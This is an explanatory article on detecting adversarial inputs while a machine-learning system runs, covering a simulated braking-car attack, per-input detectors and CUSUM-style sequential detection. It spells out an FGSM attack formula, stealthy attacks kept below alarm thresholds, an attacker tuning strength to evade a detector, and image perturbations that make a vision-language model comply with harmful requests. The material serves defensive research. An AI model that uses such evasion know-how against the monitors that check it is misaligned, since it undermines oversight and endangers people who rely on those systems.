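# Detecting adversarial inputs one at a time while a system is running

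## What changes when detection happens during operation

An adversarial input is one that an attacker has chosen or altered to cause an error in a machine-learning model or in a controller that relies on the model. Spammers word their emails to get past filters, and researchers have put black and white stickers on road signs so that a vision system misreads them. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces demonstrations against spam filters back to 2004. It notes that the most promising ways of hardening a model against such inputs reduce its accuracy or require a great deal of computation. Engineers therefore also build detectors, which score inputs and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

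A detector can process a stored collection of inputs with no time limit, or it can work online, which in this field means while the system is running. Online, inputs arrive one at a time, and the detector must produce a result for each before the system acts on that input. This restriction changes what information the detector can use and how to measure its performance.

### Attacks, faults and unfamiliar inputs

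Much of the early research treated an adversarial example as a tiny, often invisible change to an image that the model otherwise handles correctly. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) defines it more broadly, as any input that an attacker designed to cause a mistake. In one of the paper's examples, a person illegally streaming a boxing match crops the picture so that the copyright filter fails to match it. Viewers can see the cropping and do not mind. NIST's glossary has a narrower definition, which refers to a "modified" sample. The broader definition suits a running system better because an attacker can often build an input from scratch, leaving no original to compare it with.

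An adversarial input is defined by the intent behind it, but a detector can only measure properties of the input itself, usually how strange it looks. Many strange inputs don't come from an attacker.

Some abnormal inputs come from faults. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues) treats faults, errors and failures together as threats to dependability and security, but to tell attacks from accidents, it helps to reserve "fault" for unintended defects. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of shifted pixels and random noise from a failing camera. Unlike a broken camera, an adaptive attacker knows or learns how the detector works and changes behaviour in response. The attacker may settle on a stealthy attack, which stays just below the level that would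 raise an alarm.

An out-of-distribution input is one unlike the data used to train the model, whether or not anyone meant harm. *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) describes a simulated emergency-braking system that was trained in light rain and then run in heavier rain. In one run, its distance estimate was wrong by almost 11 m and the car crashed, although no one had attacked the system. In another, the detector's score jumped when a speed-limit sign came into view, but the car stopped safely. Unfamiliar inputs can therefore be dangerous or harmless. Familiar inputs can also be adversarial. For example, someone who holds up a genuine stop sign beside a motorway supplies an adversarial input that may resemble thousands of training images.

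Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025) distinguish ordinary model errors, out-of-distribution errors and attacks in *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception*, and conclude that no single monitor covers all three. These categories overlap, but a detector for one does not automatically work for the others.

### A score, a threshold and a fallback

The score can be almost any number that tends to be higher for attacks. In the braking study, a second neural network compresses each camera image and then rebuilds it. Cai and Koutsoukos trained this network only on normal images, so it rebuilds normal images well and strange ones badly. The score is the difference between the image and its reconstruction. This number means little by itself, so they compare it with the scores of normal images held out of training. The share of held-out images that score at least as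 high as the new one is its conformal p-value. If 10 out of 1,000 score at least as high, the p-value is 0.01.

The threshold turns the score into a decision. If the detector raises an alarm whenever the p-value is below 0.01, about 1 percent of normal inputs will trigger one, provided that normal inputs in operation resemble the held-out ones. An alarm with no attack under way is a false alarm. An attack is missed if it raises no alarm, or raises one too late to prevent the harm. Lowering the threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed attacks. A stateful detector has more evidence because it uses earlier inputs as well as the current one. The standard example is CUSUM, which keeps a running total of evidence.

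Researchers tend to neglect the fallback, which is whatever the system does after an alarm. Ferreira and colleagues found that most monitoring studies go no further than raising the alarm. The options they list for vehicles all have drawbacks. The car can switch to a simpler controller, but one that needs no camera is hard to design. It can hand over to the driver, which is dangerous when the reaction has to be fast, or brake hard, which is dangerous on a motorway. A language-model service has an easier choice because it can refuse a request, though a mistaken refusal still leaves the user without an answer.

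### One frame from camera to brake

Cai, Li and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems using Variational Autoencoder for Regression*, attacked a similar braking system in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. A car travels at 26.93 m/s, about 97 km/h, towards a stopped car 98 m ahead. Its camera takes 20 images a second. A neural network estimates the distance to the stopped car from each image, with an average error of 0.40 m on test images. A controller uses that estimate and the car's speed to set the brake, with the goal of stopping between 1 and 3 m short of the stopped car.

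The network takes about 4 milliseconds to estimate the distance in the first frame at roughly 98 m. The controller uses this estimate and the car's speed to set the braking force, and the car begins to slow. The next image arrives 50 milliseconds after the first, when the car has moved about 1.35 m, and the cycle repeats. In a normal run, the car stops 1.83 m short after 140 cycles, or 7 seconds. The controller has no other source for the distance, so if the network's estimate is wrong, the braking force will be wrong too.

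Now suppose that an attacker can alter the images on their way from the camera to the network. Cai and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method, a standard attack. It works out, for every pixel, whether a brighter or a darker value would push the network's output towards a target that the attacker has picked, here 100 m, and then moves every pixel a small step that way:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ |f(x) − 100|²), with ε = 0.02

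Here x is the image, x′ the altered image and f(x) the estimated distance. In the illustrated run, the alterations began 1.2 seconds in. The estimate rose gradually until it was almost 20 m too long, so the controller braked too gently and the car hit the one in front.

A rough calculation shows why a 20 m overestimate is enough to cause a collision. Suppose the car is 40 m from the obstacle at 17 m/s, and a simplified controller always picks the steady braking rate that would stop it 2 m short. The car needs to brake at 17² / (2 × 38), or about 3.8 m/s². With an estimate of 60 m, the controller picks 17² / (2 × 58), or about 2.5 m/s². If the estimate stays 20 m too long throughout the approach, the car hits the obstacle at about 9.5 m/s (34 km/h).

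This crash results from many altered frames, each of which reduces braking a little. At first the car can still make up the loss by braking harder, but eventually it can't. The deadline is the last moment when an alarm can still prevent the harm, and the detection delay is the time from the start of the attack to the alarm.

Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the attack is somewhat artificial, because it edits the digital image directly and may be impossible to reproduce with real objects on a real road. Attacks using painted lines and stickers work in the physical world, but they give the attacker far less control over each pixel.

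### What the running system lacks

An analyst with a recording of that drive would have little trouble finding the adversarial input. Unlike the detector in the car, she could see where the estimate diverges from the true distance, go back to the frame where the divergence began, and run any software she liked on it overnight.

A detector running during operation cannot see future inputs. In the rain study, a speed-limit sign raised the score, which fell again once the car had passed the sign. Anyone looking at the whole curve can tell that the jump was harmless, but at the moment of the jump, a harmless sign and the first frame of an attack can produce the same score.

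A detector has no labels during operation. A simulator provides the true distance at every step, so researchers can plot the error, but a car on the road has only the estimate. Ferreira and colleagues call this the oracle problem. The usual remedy is to record everything and label it later, which helps the next version of the system but not the current drive. An alarm can also make labeling harder, because if the car brakes and no crash follows, it may never become clear whether there would have been one.

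A running system also can't take the same image again. Once the brake has acted, the car is somewhere else, and the next image depends on what the system did with the last one. In a stored test set, the images stay the same whatever the model outputs. This may be part of why offline tests make systems look better than they are. Ferreira and colleagues cite work by Haq and co-workers in which simulation exposed several safety violations that offline testing had missed.

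Computing time is the most concrete loss. The detector that Cai and colleagues built reconstructs each image several times, because more reconstructions give more evidence. On a desktop computer with a dedicated graphics card, five reconstructions took about 19 milliseconds, ten took 38, and twenty took about 76. They describe these times as much smaller than the 50 milliseconds between frames, which is fair for five reconstructions, but twenty take longer than that interval. A detector that needs 76 milliseconds per frame must skip frames or fall behind. If it queued them all, its result for the twentieth frame would come nearly 0.6 seconds after the camera took the picture.

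### Two ways to grade a detector

Researchers mostly grade detectors offline. Ferreira and colleagues describe the common method as attacking a standard set of test images and measuring how well the detector tells the normal images from the attacked ones. Accuracy is the share of images it classifies correctly. The area under the curve, or AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked input scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. AUC is attractive because it does not depend on the choice of threshold.

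Neither number includes time. Both also tend to come from test sets in which about half the inputs are attacks, while in operation the base rate, the share of inputs that are attacks, is usually close to zero. Another common measure, listed by Ferreira and colleagues, is the share of bad inputs a detector catches when its threshold accepts 95 percent of the good ones. On a camera with 20 frames a second, rejecting the other 5 percent of good frames means an average of one false alarm every second.

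Evaluating a detector in a running system requires other measures. The mean time between false alarms is the average running time between alarms when there is no attack. Detection delay is how long the detector takes to respond to an attack, in frames or seconds, and the share of attacks caught before the deadline shows how often it responds in time. Ferreira and colleagues also describe measures for the whole system: the safety a monitor adds, the hazard that remains, and the availability lost to unnecessary interventions.

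The two kinds of measure can rank detectors in opposite orders. For example, two hypothetical detectors for the braking car might each be tested on 10,000 normal frames and 10,000 attacked ones.

Detector A scores every attacked frame above 99 percent of the normal frames. The other 1 percent, which contain glare or odd road signs, score higher than any attacked frame, so its AUC is 0.99. Detector B scores half of the attacked frames above every normal frame in the test, but scores the other half no differently from normal frames, so its AUC is 0.75. Suppose that in long operation one normal frame in a million sets off B, and that the deadline falls ten frames after the attack begins.

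| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the test set | 99.5% | 75% |
| AUC | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| Mean time between false alarms | 5 seconds | about 14 hours |
| Average alarm during an attack | first attacked frame | second attacked frame |
| Attacks caught within ten frames | 100% | 99.9% |

Detector A would make the car brake unnecessarily twelve times a minute. Raising its threshold enough to prevent false alarms from glare would also make it miss every attack. Detector B misses half of the attacked frames, but an attack on this car has to last for many frames, and if the misses are independent, the chance of missing ten in a row is one in 1,024.

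That last figure holds only if B's misses fall at random within each attack. If B instead caught every frame of some attacks and no frame of others, half of all attacks would get through however long they lasted, and its AUC would still be 0.75. The test set's ten thousand normal frames also cover only a little over eight minutes of driving, which is far too short to show whether a detector raises a false alarm once an hour or once a day.

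Researchers have responded to these constraints in three ways. Some judge each input on its own, because an attacker may need only one adversarial input to succeed. Others combine evidence across inputs, because a sign of attack that is too weak to be convincing in one frame can become convincing over ten. Others assume that some attacks will get past any detector, so they design the system to limit the damage an undetected attack can do.

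## The case for judging each input on its own

A face-recognition lock opens after one match, so if an attacker gets one altered image past the recognition model, an alarm on the next image comes too late. Similarly, Xu, Evans and Qi point out in *Feature Squeezing* (2017) that a malware author may need only one file that keeps its harmful behaviour while the classifier labels it benign. In both cases, a detector has to catch the first adversarial input before the system acts on it, so one that waits for more evidence cannot prevent the harm.

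A detector that judges each input on its own doesn't wait for more inputs, so the only delay it adds is the time it takes to compute a score. It also doesn't have to work out which inputs come from the same attacker, which is hard for a service with thousands of anonymous users. An attacker can't dilute the evidence by sending harmless inputs between the adversarial ones. Better single-input scores also help stateful detectors such as CUSUM, which adds up the scores of individual inputs.

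The system has to hold back the model's answer until the detector has finished. *AdvScan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2026) calls this gated output, and also describes a passive monitor, which lets the answer through at once and raises any alarm afterwards. A passive monitor barely slows the system, but the lock would open before any alarm was raised.

The most obvious score is the model's confidence in its own answer, but attacks often raise that confidence, so researchers look for other evidence. In a bachelor's thesis from Karlsruhe, *Adversarial Attack Detection using Normalizing Flows*, Gasimov (2026) attacked traffic-sign classifiers with methods including projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) in small steps. For one classifier on computer-generated signs, low confidence had an AUC of only 0.19 as a warning of PGD, meaning that the attacked image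 had higher confidence than a clean one about four times out of five.

### Comparing answers on an input and an altered copy

A good classifier usually still recognises a stop sign after slight blurring. An adversarial change tends to be more fragile, because it depends on the exact values of many pixels. Feature squeezing, which Xu and colleagues introduced, relies on this difference. They run the classifier on the image and on a simplified copy, and flag the image if the two outputs differ by more than a threshold.

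One way to simplify an image is to reduce its colour levels. An ordinary image stores each colour as a value from 0 to 255. If the copy has only 16 levels, an original value of 130 and an altered value of 133 end up at the same level, and the alteration disappears. This fails when the two values lie on either side of a boundary, as 127 and 129 do, because they end up a whole level apart. Xu and colleagues also smooth the image, which reduces differences between neighbouring pixels, and they combine several simplifications in one detector.

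They tested the combination on eleven attacks. It detected 98 percent of adversarial images on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 85 percent on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two sets of photographs, with false alarms on about 5 percent of normal images. *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports similar accuracy, 98.8 percent on MNIST and 87.5 percent on CIFAR-10, against the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that fools the model. None of the eleven attacks was designed to evade the detector, a limitation that the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes.

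Kantaros, Carpenter and colleagues (2020), in *VisionGuard*, used ordinary JPEG compression instead, at a high quality setting. A short summary of *VisionGuard* gives the reasoning: engineers have spent more than fifty years designing compression for real images, so it should preserve a real image better than an attacked one. The classifier first computes g(x), a list of probabilities for the possible classes of image x. The software then compresses x to make a copy, x′, and the classifier computes g(x′). The score J measures how far apart the two lists are:

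J = min( D(g(x), g(x′)), D(g(x′), g(x)) ), where D(p, q) = Σ p_c · log(p_c / q_c)

The sum runs over the classes c. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two lists are identical. Its value can change depending on which list comes first, so the detector computes it both ways and keeps the smaller result.

For example, suppose the classifier gives a clean image a probability of 0.90 for "stop" and 0.10 for "speed limit", and compression changes these to 0.88 and 0.12. The score is about 0.002. If compressing an attacked image changes the probabilities from 0.90 and 0.10 to 0.30 and 0.70, the score is about 0.79. This check requires one compression and a second run of the classifier for every image.

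On MNIST, the AUC ranged from 0.57 to 0.96 depending on the attack and its strength, and it was below 0.90 in seven of the thirteen attack settings. The summary's claim that the AUC is always above 0.90 may be true of larger images, but it is not true of MNIST. *Real-Time Detectors for Digital and Physical Adversarial Inputs to Perception Systems* (Kantaros, Carpenter and colleagues, 2021) extended the tests to physically altered traffic signs and to data from a moving vehicle. The 2020 paper mostly leaves out attackers who know the detector, apart from a preliminary test that varied the compression at random.

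### Distance from normal data

Other detectors compare an input with a record of what normal inputs look like. Simple comparisons of raw pixels work poorly, because two photographs of the same sign can differ in almost every pixel. A neural network's internal features, the numbers its layers compute on the way to an answer, are more useful because similar objects tend to produce similar numbers.

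The kernel density detector is a standard example. It takes the features z of the new image and compares them with the features zᵢ of each training image in the class that the model has predicted:

KD(x) = Σᵢ k(zᵢ, z)

The function k is large when two sets of features are close together and near zero when they are far apart. If a picture that the model labels a stop sign has features unlike those of the stop signs in training, the total is low and the detector raises an alarm. *Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Robotic Perception* (Sharawy, Nakshbandi and Grigorescu, 2026) proposes this score for robots but reports neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate.

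Kantaros and colleagues found that on MNIST, the kernel density detector's AUC rose from 0.56 to 0.92 as the strength of FGSM increased from 0.01 to 0.2. Compression had an AUC of only 0.57 at a strength of 0.2, but it did better than kernel density on a weak version of PGD, with an AUC of 0.94 compared to 0.84. Neither method is enough for all attacks, even on small images of digits.

The detector also has to store features for every training image. Preparing the detector for ImageNet took about 38 hours, and the result was little better than guessing. A less demanding approach is to summarise the stored features as a few bell-shaped clusters and measure how well a new input fits them. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes this for driving, but covers unfamiliar scenes rather than attacks. *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural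 Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025) describes a method with two heatmaps for each class, one from clean images and one from attacked images. This method raises an alarm if the new input's heatmap is closer to the attacked one. It needs no threshold, but it does need examples of an attack in advance.

The braking detector of Cai and Koutsoukos is another type, a reconstruction detector, which rebuilds each image with a network called an autoencoder. MagNet, an earlier detector, compares the classifier's outputs for the original and rebuilt images, much as VisionGuard does with compressed images. Training the autoencoder can be a serious obstacle. Kantaros and colleagues could not train one for ImageNet within two weeks.

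Gasimov's results for this approach were poor. A baseline variational autoencoder trained on clean traffic signs had an AUC between 0.51 and 0.70 across all the tests. One likely reason is that an autoencoder loses fine detail from every image, so a small adversarial change adds little to the existing reconstruction error.

### Small classifiers trained on attacks

A detector can also learn the difference between clean and attacked inputs from examples of both. Kantaros and colleagues describe an earlier detector of this kind. It makes 45 altered copies of each MNIST digit, runs the model on each copy, and feeds the resulting 450 numbers to a second network. Running the model 45 times per input is a lot of computation for a system with a deadline.

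*FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) detects adversarial images without running the protected model. It reduces each image to 51 numbers. Nine describe how the image's detail divides between coarse and fine patterns, 39 describe changes in brightness and their directions, two describe edges and texture, and one measures the distance from a reference set of normal images. A classifier with 1,000 to 30,000 parameters, compared with around a million in conventional deep detectors, then decides whether the image is adversarial.

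Yang and colleagues tested the detector on FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner and DAmageNet, a ready-made collection of adversarial images. When training and testing used the same attack, accuracy was between 97.8 and 99.85 percent. When the attacks differed, the lowest accuracy was 86.17 percent, for a detector trained on Carlini-Wagner images and tested on DAmageNet. Its AUC in that test was 0.99, so it still gave nearly all adversarial images higher scores than clean ones. Much of the error must therefore have come from a threshold that suited Carlini-Wagner images but not DAmageNet.

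The accuracy figure also doesn't determine the false-alarm rate. Half the test images were clean, so 99.85 percent accuracy could mean anything from no false alarms to false alarms on 0.3 percent of clean images. At 0.3 percent, a detector checking 20 camera frames a second would raise a false alarm about every 17 seconds. None of the main experiments included an attacker who tried to evade the detector.

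### Setting the threshold from clean data

Operators rarely have examples of the attack they will face, but they usually have plenty of normal inputs. Gasimov's thesis, like the braking study, therefore sets the threshold using the scores of held-out clean images. This requires no knowledge of the attack, but it doesn't guarantee how many attacks the detector will catch.

VisionGuard's threshold is less suitable for a running system. Kantaros and colleagues attack a set of clean images, plot the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for many thresholds, and choose the point closest to perfect detection with no false alarms. This weights both kinds of error equally, so a threshold with 5 percent false alarms and 10 percent missed attacks would rank above one with 0.1 percent false alarms and 20 percent missed attacks. The second would usually be better in a system where attacks are rare.

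A few hundred clean examples are too few to directly measure a false-alarm rate as low as one in 100,000, so the engineer must either collect far more or assume a shape for the distribution of scores. Paul and Zuzak assume a shape in AdvScan, a detector for neural networks on microcontrollers, the small chips inside devices such as voice-controlled appliances.

AdvScan measures the chip's power consumption, using a resistor on the supply line to track the current drawn while the chip runs the network's final layer. Before deployment, the operator records the power consumption for about 100 clean inputs in each class, filters out noise, and picks one recording per class as the template. The correlation of each remaining recording with the template shows how much clean inputs normally vary. During operation, the detector compares each new recording with the template for the class the model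 predicted. If an attacker alters a zero so that the model reads it as a six, the network's activity, and therefore the chip's power consumption, still differs from that for a genuine six.

The detector uses a t-test to turn the similarity into a p-value, and raises an alarm if the p-value is below 0.00001. With about 100 clean recordings, that threshold corresponds to a similarity between four and five standard deviations from the clean average. The calculation assumes that clean similarities follow a bell curve. Paul and Zuzak checked this with a standard test on 100 values, which can show that the middle of the distribution fits but provides almost no evidence about events as rare as one in 100,000.

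Their direct count of errors is better evidence. They ran 318,400 inputs on two microcontrollers, with models for digits, photographs and spoken commands. The attacks were FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner. AdvScan missed 40 attacks and raised no false alarms. The abstract gives 99.984 percent as the share of adversarial examples detected, but that figure is the accuracy over clean and attacked inputs together on one of the two chips.

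Paul and Zuzak don't say how many of the inputs were clean. If half were, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as about one in 53,000, at 95 percent confidence, even though they saw none. For a camera with 20 frames a second, that would mean up to one false alarm every 44 minutes. The result is still far better than feature squeezing's 5 percent, although it comes from small models under laboratory conditions. Ageing hardware can shift the power readings, so operators have to repeat the calibration periodically.

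AdvScan is fast enough for gated output when it runs on the same chip as the model. The whole process takes about 2.6 milliseconds, including about 1 for the model itself. By the paper's calculation, sending the recording to a second chip would raise the total to about 13 milliseconds over a fast connection and 871 over a slow one.

### Pixels alone or pixels with features

Gasimov's thesis asks whether a detector does better if it sees only the image or also sees the protected model's internal features. The detector is a normalizing flow, a neural network whose steps can all run in reverse. Training adjusts it so that normal images x end up as points g(x) that follow a simple bell curve. Because the steps are reversible, the network can compute how probable an image is:

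log p(x) = log p_Z(g(x)) + log |det ∂g(x)/∂x|

The first term on the right is the log-probability density of g(x) under the bell curve. The second corrects for how much the network stretches or squeezes the space around x. An image with a low p(x) is unlike the clean training images, so the detector flags it.

Gasimov trained one version of the detector on the pixels of clean traffic signs and another on the pixels plus the output of an early layer of the classifier. The tests covered four sets of signs, six classifiers and three attacks: FGSM, PGD and a stronger form of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The strongest attack cut one classifier's accuracy on American signs from 99.85 to 0.65 percent. The attacker knew everything about the classifier but did not know about the detector.

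The thesis's results are mixed, although it concludes that the pixel-only version is strictly superior. The version with features had the higher AUC in 39 of the 72 comparisons: 15 of 18 on American signs, 15 of 18 on Slovenian signs, 9 of 18 on computer-generated signs and none on German signs. In one test on Slovenian signs, adding features raised the AUC from 0.80 to 0.98.

Gasimov argues that features mislead the detector because a successful attack makes the model's internal activity resemble that of the class the attacker wants. This is plausible for the deepest layers, where the thesis reports worse detection. It can't be the whole explanation, because the Mahalanobis distance, a standard measure usually applied to deep features, did well in the same tests, with AUCs from 0.75 to 0.995. This measure accounts for how much normal inputs vary in each direction.

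The difference in speed is clearer. On a powerful graphics card, the pixel-only version added 0.3 milliseconds per image, compared with 3 to 22 milliseconds for the version with features. Gasimov considers the slower version unusable in a vehicle, but even 22 milliseconds fits within the 50 between frames in the braking example. A car's computer might take longer. None of the thesis's tables gives a false-alarm rate, so it is unclear how either version would perform at a threshold where false alarms were rare enough for a driver to tolerate.

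### How different one input has to look

All these detectors assume that any input that fools the model also differs from normal inputs by more than normal inputs differ from one another. *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (2016) provides some evidence for this. In one experiment, the attack had to produce class probabilities typical of clean images, and it could do so only by making the image visibly worse.

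Paul and Zuzak tested the assumption with an attacker who knew AdvScan's threshold. The attacker began with a strong alteration and weakened it until the alarm stopped. In 500 runs for each attack, every alteration weak enough to escape detection was also too weak to fool the model. However, this attacker could only change the strength of a standard attack and did not search for alterations that keep power consumption normal. Attacks designed for a specific detector have defeated many earlier detectors.

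Smaller alterations are also harder to detect. Yang and colleagues tested FeatureLens on images that attackers had altered to make a vision-language model comply with harmful requests. Its accuracy was 98.2 percent when the alterations had no limit, and 86.8 percent when each colour value could change by at most 16 out of 255. Gasimov's attacks could change each value by about 25, so the AUC figures in the thesis may overstate how well the detector works.

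Some adversarial inputs contain no alteration, such as the genuine stop sign beside a motorway. Compressing the image won't change the classifier's output, and the image's features will be close to those of other stop signs, so a detector that checks only this image may find nothing unusual. In the braking example, an attacker could also shift the distance estimate only slightly in each frame, so every frame might score within the normal range.

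## The case for accumulating evidence across inputs

A detector that adds up evidence over several inputs can catch an attack even when each attacked input looks normal on its own. Gathering that evidence delays detection, and statisticians have worked out the shortest possible delay for a given rate of false alarms.

### How much evidence one input carries

Suppose a detector scores every camera frame. The scores of normal frames follow a Gaussian distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and an attack shifts this distribution up by 1. The two distributions overlap so much that nearly a third of attacked frames score below 0.5 and nearly a third of normal frames score above it.

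The log-likelihood ratio measures how strongly a score x favours one curve over the other:

ℓ(x) = log( p₁(x) / p₀(x) )

Here p₀ and p₁ are the probability densities of normal and attacked scores, and log is the natural logarithm. For these two curves, the formula simplifies to ℓ(x) = x − 1/2. A score of 1.6 gives 1.1, so that score is about three times as likely during an attack as during normal operation (e^1.1 ≈ 3). A score of 0.3 gives −0.2, which is weak evidence that the frame is normal. If the scores are independent, the evidence from several frames is the sum of their log-likelihood ratios.

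The average of ℓ(x) over attacked frames is the Kullback-Leibler divergence D, which VisionGuard also uses to compare two lists of probabilities. In this example D is 1/2, so on average each attacked frame adds half a unit of evidence and each normal frame subtracts half a unit. If an attack moves the curve by δ instead of 1, D is δ²/2, so an attack that moves the curve half as far adds a quarter as much evidence per frame.

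### Wald's test and Page's running total

In *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, Wald (1945) used this sum to decide between two explanations for a series of observations. The test adds ℓ(x) for each observation until the total crosses an upper limit, which means "attack", or a lower limit, which means "normal". For error rates of 1 percent in each direction, the limits in the example are about 4.6 and −4.6. The test then needs about 9 frames on average, while a test that fixes the number of frames in advance needs 22. In 1948, Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with error rates at least as low needs fewer observations on average, whichever explanation is true.

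Wald's test assumes that the observations are either all normal or all attacked, but in a running system an attack usually begins after a long period of normal operation. If the detector kept adding, an hour of normal frames at 20 a second would lower the total to about −36,000. An attack would then have to last an hour just to bring the total back to zero.

E. S. Page solved this problem in 1954 in *Continuous Inspection Schemes*, a paper on quality control. His cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative:

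W₀ = 0, Wₙ = max( 0, Wₙ₋₁ + ℓ(xₙ) )

The detector raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold h. Suppose the first five scores are 0.3, −0.8, 1.6, 0.9 and 2.1, with log-likelihood ratios of −0.2, −1.3, 1.1, 0.4 and 1.6. W stays at 0 for two frames and then rises to 1.1, 1.5 and 3.1. Nearly 2 percent of normal frames score 2.1 or more, so even the highest of these scores would be weak evidence on its own.

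The reset also lets the detector work without knowing when the attack began, while storing only one number, W. W equals the total evidence for an attack that has continued since whichever starting frame gives the largest total, or zero if no starting frame gives a positive total.

### Why the threshold limits false alarms

A betting argument shows how h controls the false-alarm rate. In this argument, a new gambler arrives at every frame with £1 and bets that an attack has begun. Each frame multiplies the money of every gambler present by p₁(x)/p₀(x). During normal operation this ratio averages exactly 1, so the bets are fair. After n frames the gamblers have brought in £n, and on average they still hold £n between them.

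Whenever W is above zero, it is the logarithm of the richest gambler's money. An alarm at threshold h therefore means one gambler holds at least £e^h. Since the gamblers can't hold more on average than they brought, the average number of frames before a false alarm is at least e^h. At 20 frames a second, an hour contains 72,000 frames, so a threshold of log 72,000 ≈ 11.2 is enough to limit false alarms to an average of one an hour.

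Lorden used a similar idea in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution* (1971). According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), an article on his work, he analysed change detectors using one-sided tests, which can only decide in favour of a change. Each gambler in the argument above runs one of these tests from a different starting frame.

A detector can have a long average time to a false alarm and still often raise one almost immediately. For example, a detector that raises a false alarm on the first frame half the time, and after two hours otherwise, still averages one hour. Ramdas (2026) shows in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* that detectors built from fair or unfavourable bets can't behave like this. If such a detector raises its alarm when the bets reach b, the chance of a false alarm within the first t frames is at most t/b. With b at 72,000, the chance of a false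 alarm in the first minute is at most 1 in 60.

### Why accumulation shortens the wait

During an attack W rises by about D per frame, so it takes about h/D frames to reach the threshold. Since h is the logarithm of the required time between false alarms, γ, the delay is roughly:

delay ≈ log(γ) / D

In the example this is 11.2 / 0.5, or about 22 frames. At 20 frames a second, the alarm comes 1.1 seconds after the attack begins.

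A detector that tests each frame separately needs a threshold of about 4.19, which only one normal frame in 72,000 exceeds. Only about one attacked frame in 1,400 exceeds it, so an attack takes 70 seconds on average to trigger the alarm, while the whole approach in the braking example lasted 7 seconds.

The difference grows as the limit on false alarms becomes stricter. Allowing only one false alarm per 1,000 hours adds log(1,000) to h, so CUSUM needs about 14 more frames, and its total delay rises to 1.8 seconds. The single-frame threshold rises to about 5.55, and its average delay rises to more than five hours.

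Accumulating evidence helps much less against strong attacks. If an attack moves the scores by 5, the single-frame threshold of 4.19 catches 79 percent of attacked frames immediately. The delay formula for CUSUM gives 0.9 frames. The real delay can't be shorter than one frame, but the result indicates that one frame is usually enough. In quality engineering, *SPC slides 7*, from a course at the University of the Aegean, similarly recommends charts that use only the current observation for large, abrupt shifts and CUSUM for small, persistent ones.

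The formulas so far are only first-order approximations: e^h is a lower limit on the time between false alarms, and h/D leaves out smaller terms. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, give more precise ones. When D is the same in both directions, as it is here, they become:

mean time between false alarms ≈ (e^h − h − 1) / D

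delay ≈ (e^−h + h − 1) / D

By these formulas, a threshold of 11.2 gives a false alarm about every two hours instead of every hour. Lowering the threshold to 10.5 gives one every hour and reduces the delay to 19 frames. These formulas still ignore overshoot, the amount by which the last frame takes the total past the threshold. Ramtin and colleagues prove that the formulas become exact as the attacked scores get closer to normal ones, under conditions that bell curves satisfy. The calculations below use the lower threshold and also ignore overshoot.

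### What it means to call CUSUM optimal

Lorden compared detectors by their average delay for the worst possible starting time and the worst possible scores before it. For CUSUM, the worst case is an attack that begins when W is at zero, because any evidence already accumulated shortens the delay. He showed that CUSUM is asymptotically optimal by this measure, meaning that as the required time between false alarms grows, no other detector can beat CUSUM's delay by more than a negligible proportion. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal, even when the time between false alarms is not large.

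Other measures of delay favour other detectors. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a survey, calls Lorden's measure pessimistic because it considers the worst possible scores before the change. The Shiryaev-Roberts procedure raises an alarm when the gamblers' combined money reaches a threshold, whereas CUSUM counts only the richest gambler's money. *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009) notes that the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure is optimal for a measure equivalent to the average delay when the change comes long after monitoring began.

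Lorden's worst-case criterion is appropriate when an attacker can estimate W and begin when it is at zero. An attacker who can't estimate W will start at a fairly arbitrary moment, so the average is more informative. Timing can also affect how much damage an attack does. In *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments*, Ghafouri, Abbas and colleagues (2016) consider an attacker who knows the threshold and strikes when an undetected attack would do the most damage, such as a time of high demand in a water network. The defender then has to choose the threshold by weighing that damage against the harm from false alarms.

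These optimality results all rely on strong assumptions. Moustakides proved CUSUM optimal when the true distributions of normal and attacked scores are known, successive scores are independent, and the attack causes one lasting change. Real systems rarely meet all three conditions.

### When nobody knows the attack's distribution

The CUSUM in the example subtracts 0.5 from every score because its designer expected a shift of 1. If the attack shifts the scores by only 0.25, W still falls by 0.25 per frame on average, and the alarm depends on a chance run of high scores. The table gives the average delay for several shifts when each detector raises one false alarm an hour.

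| Actual shift | Single-frame threshold | CUSUM designed for a shift of 1 | CUSUM designed for the actual shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 21 minutes | 73 seconds | 11 seconds |
| 0.5 | 7.5 minutes | 5.5 seconds | 3.2 seconds |
| 1 | 70 seconds | 0.9 seconds | 0.9 seconds |
| 2 | 3.5 seconds | 0.3 seconds | 0.3 seconds |

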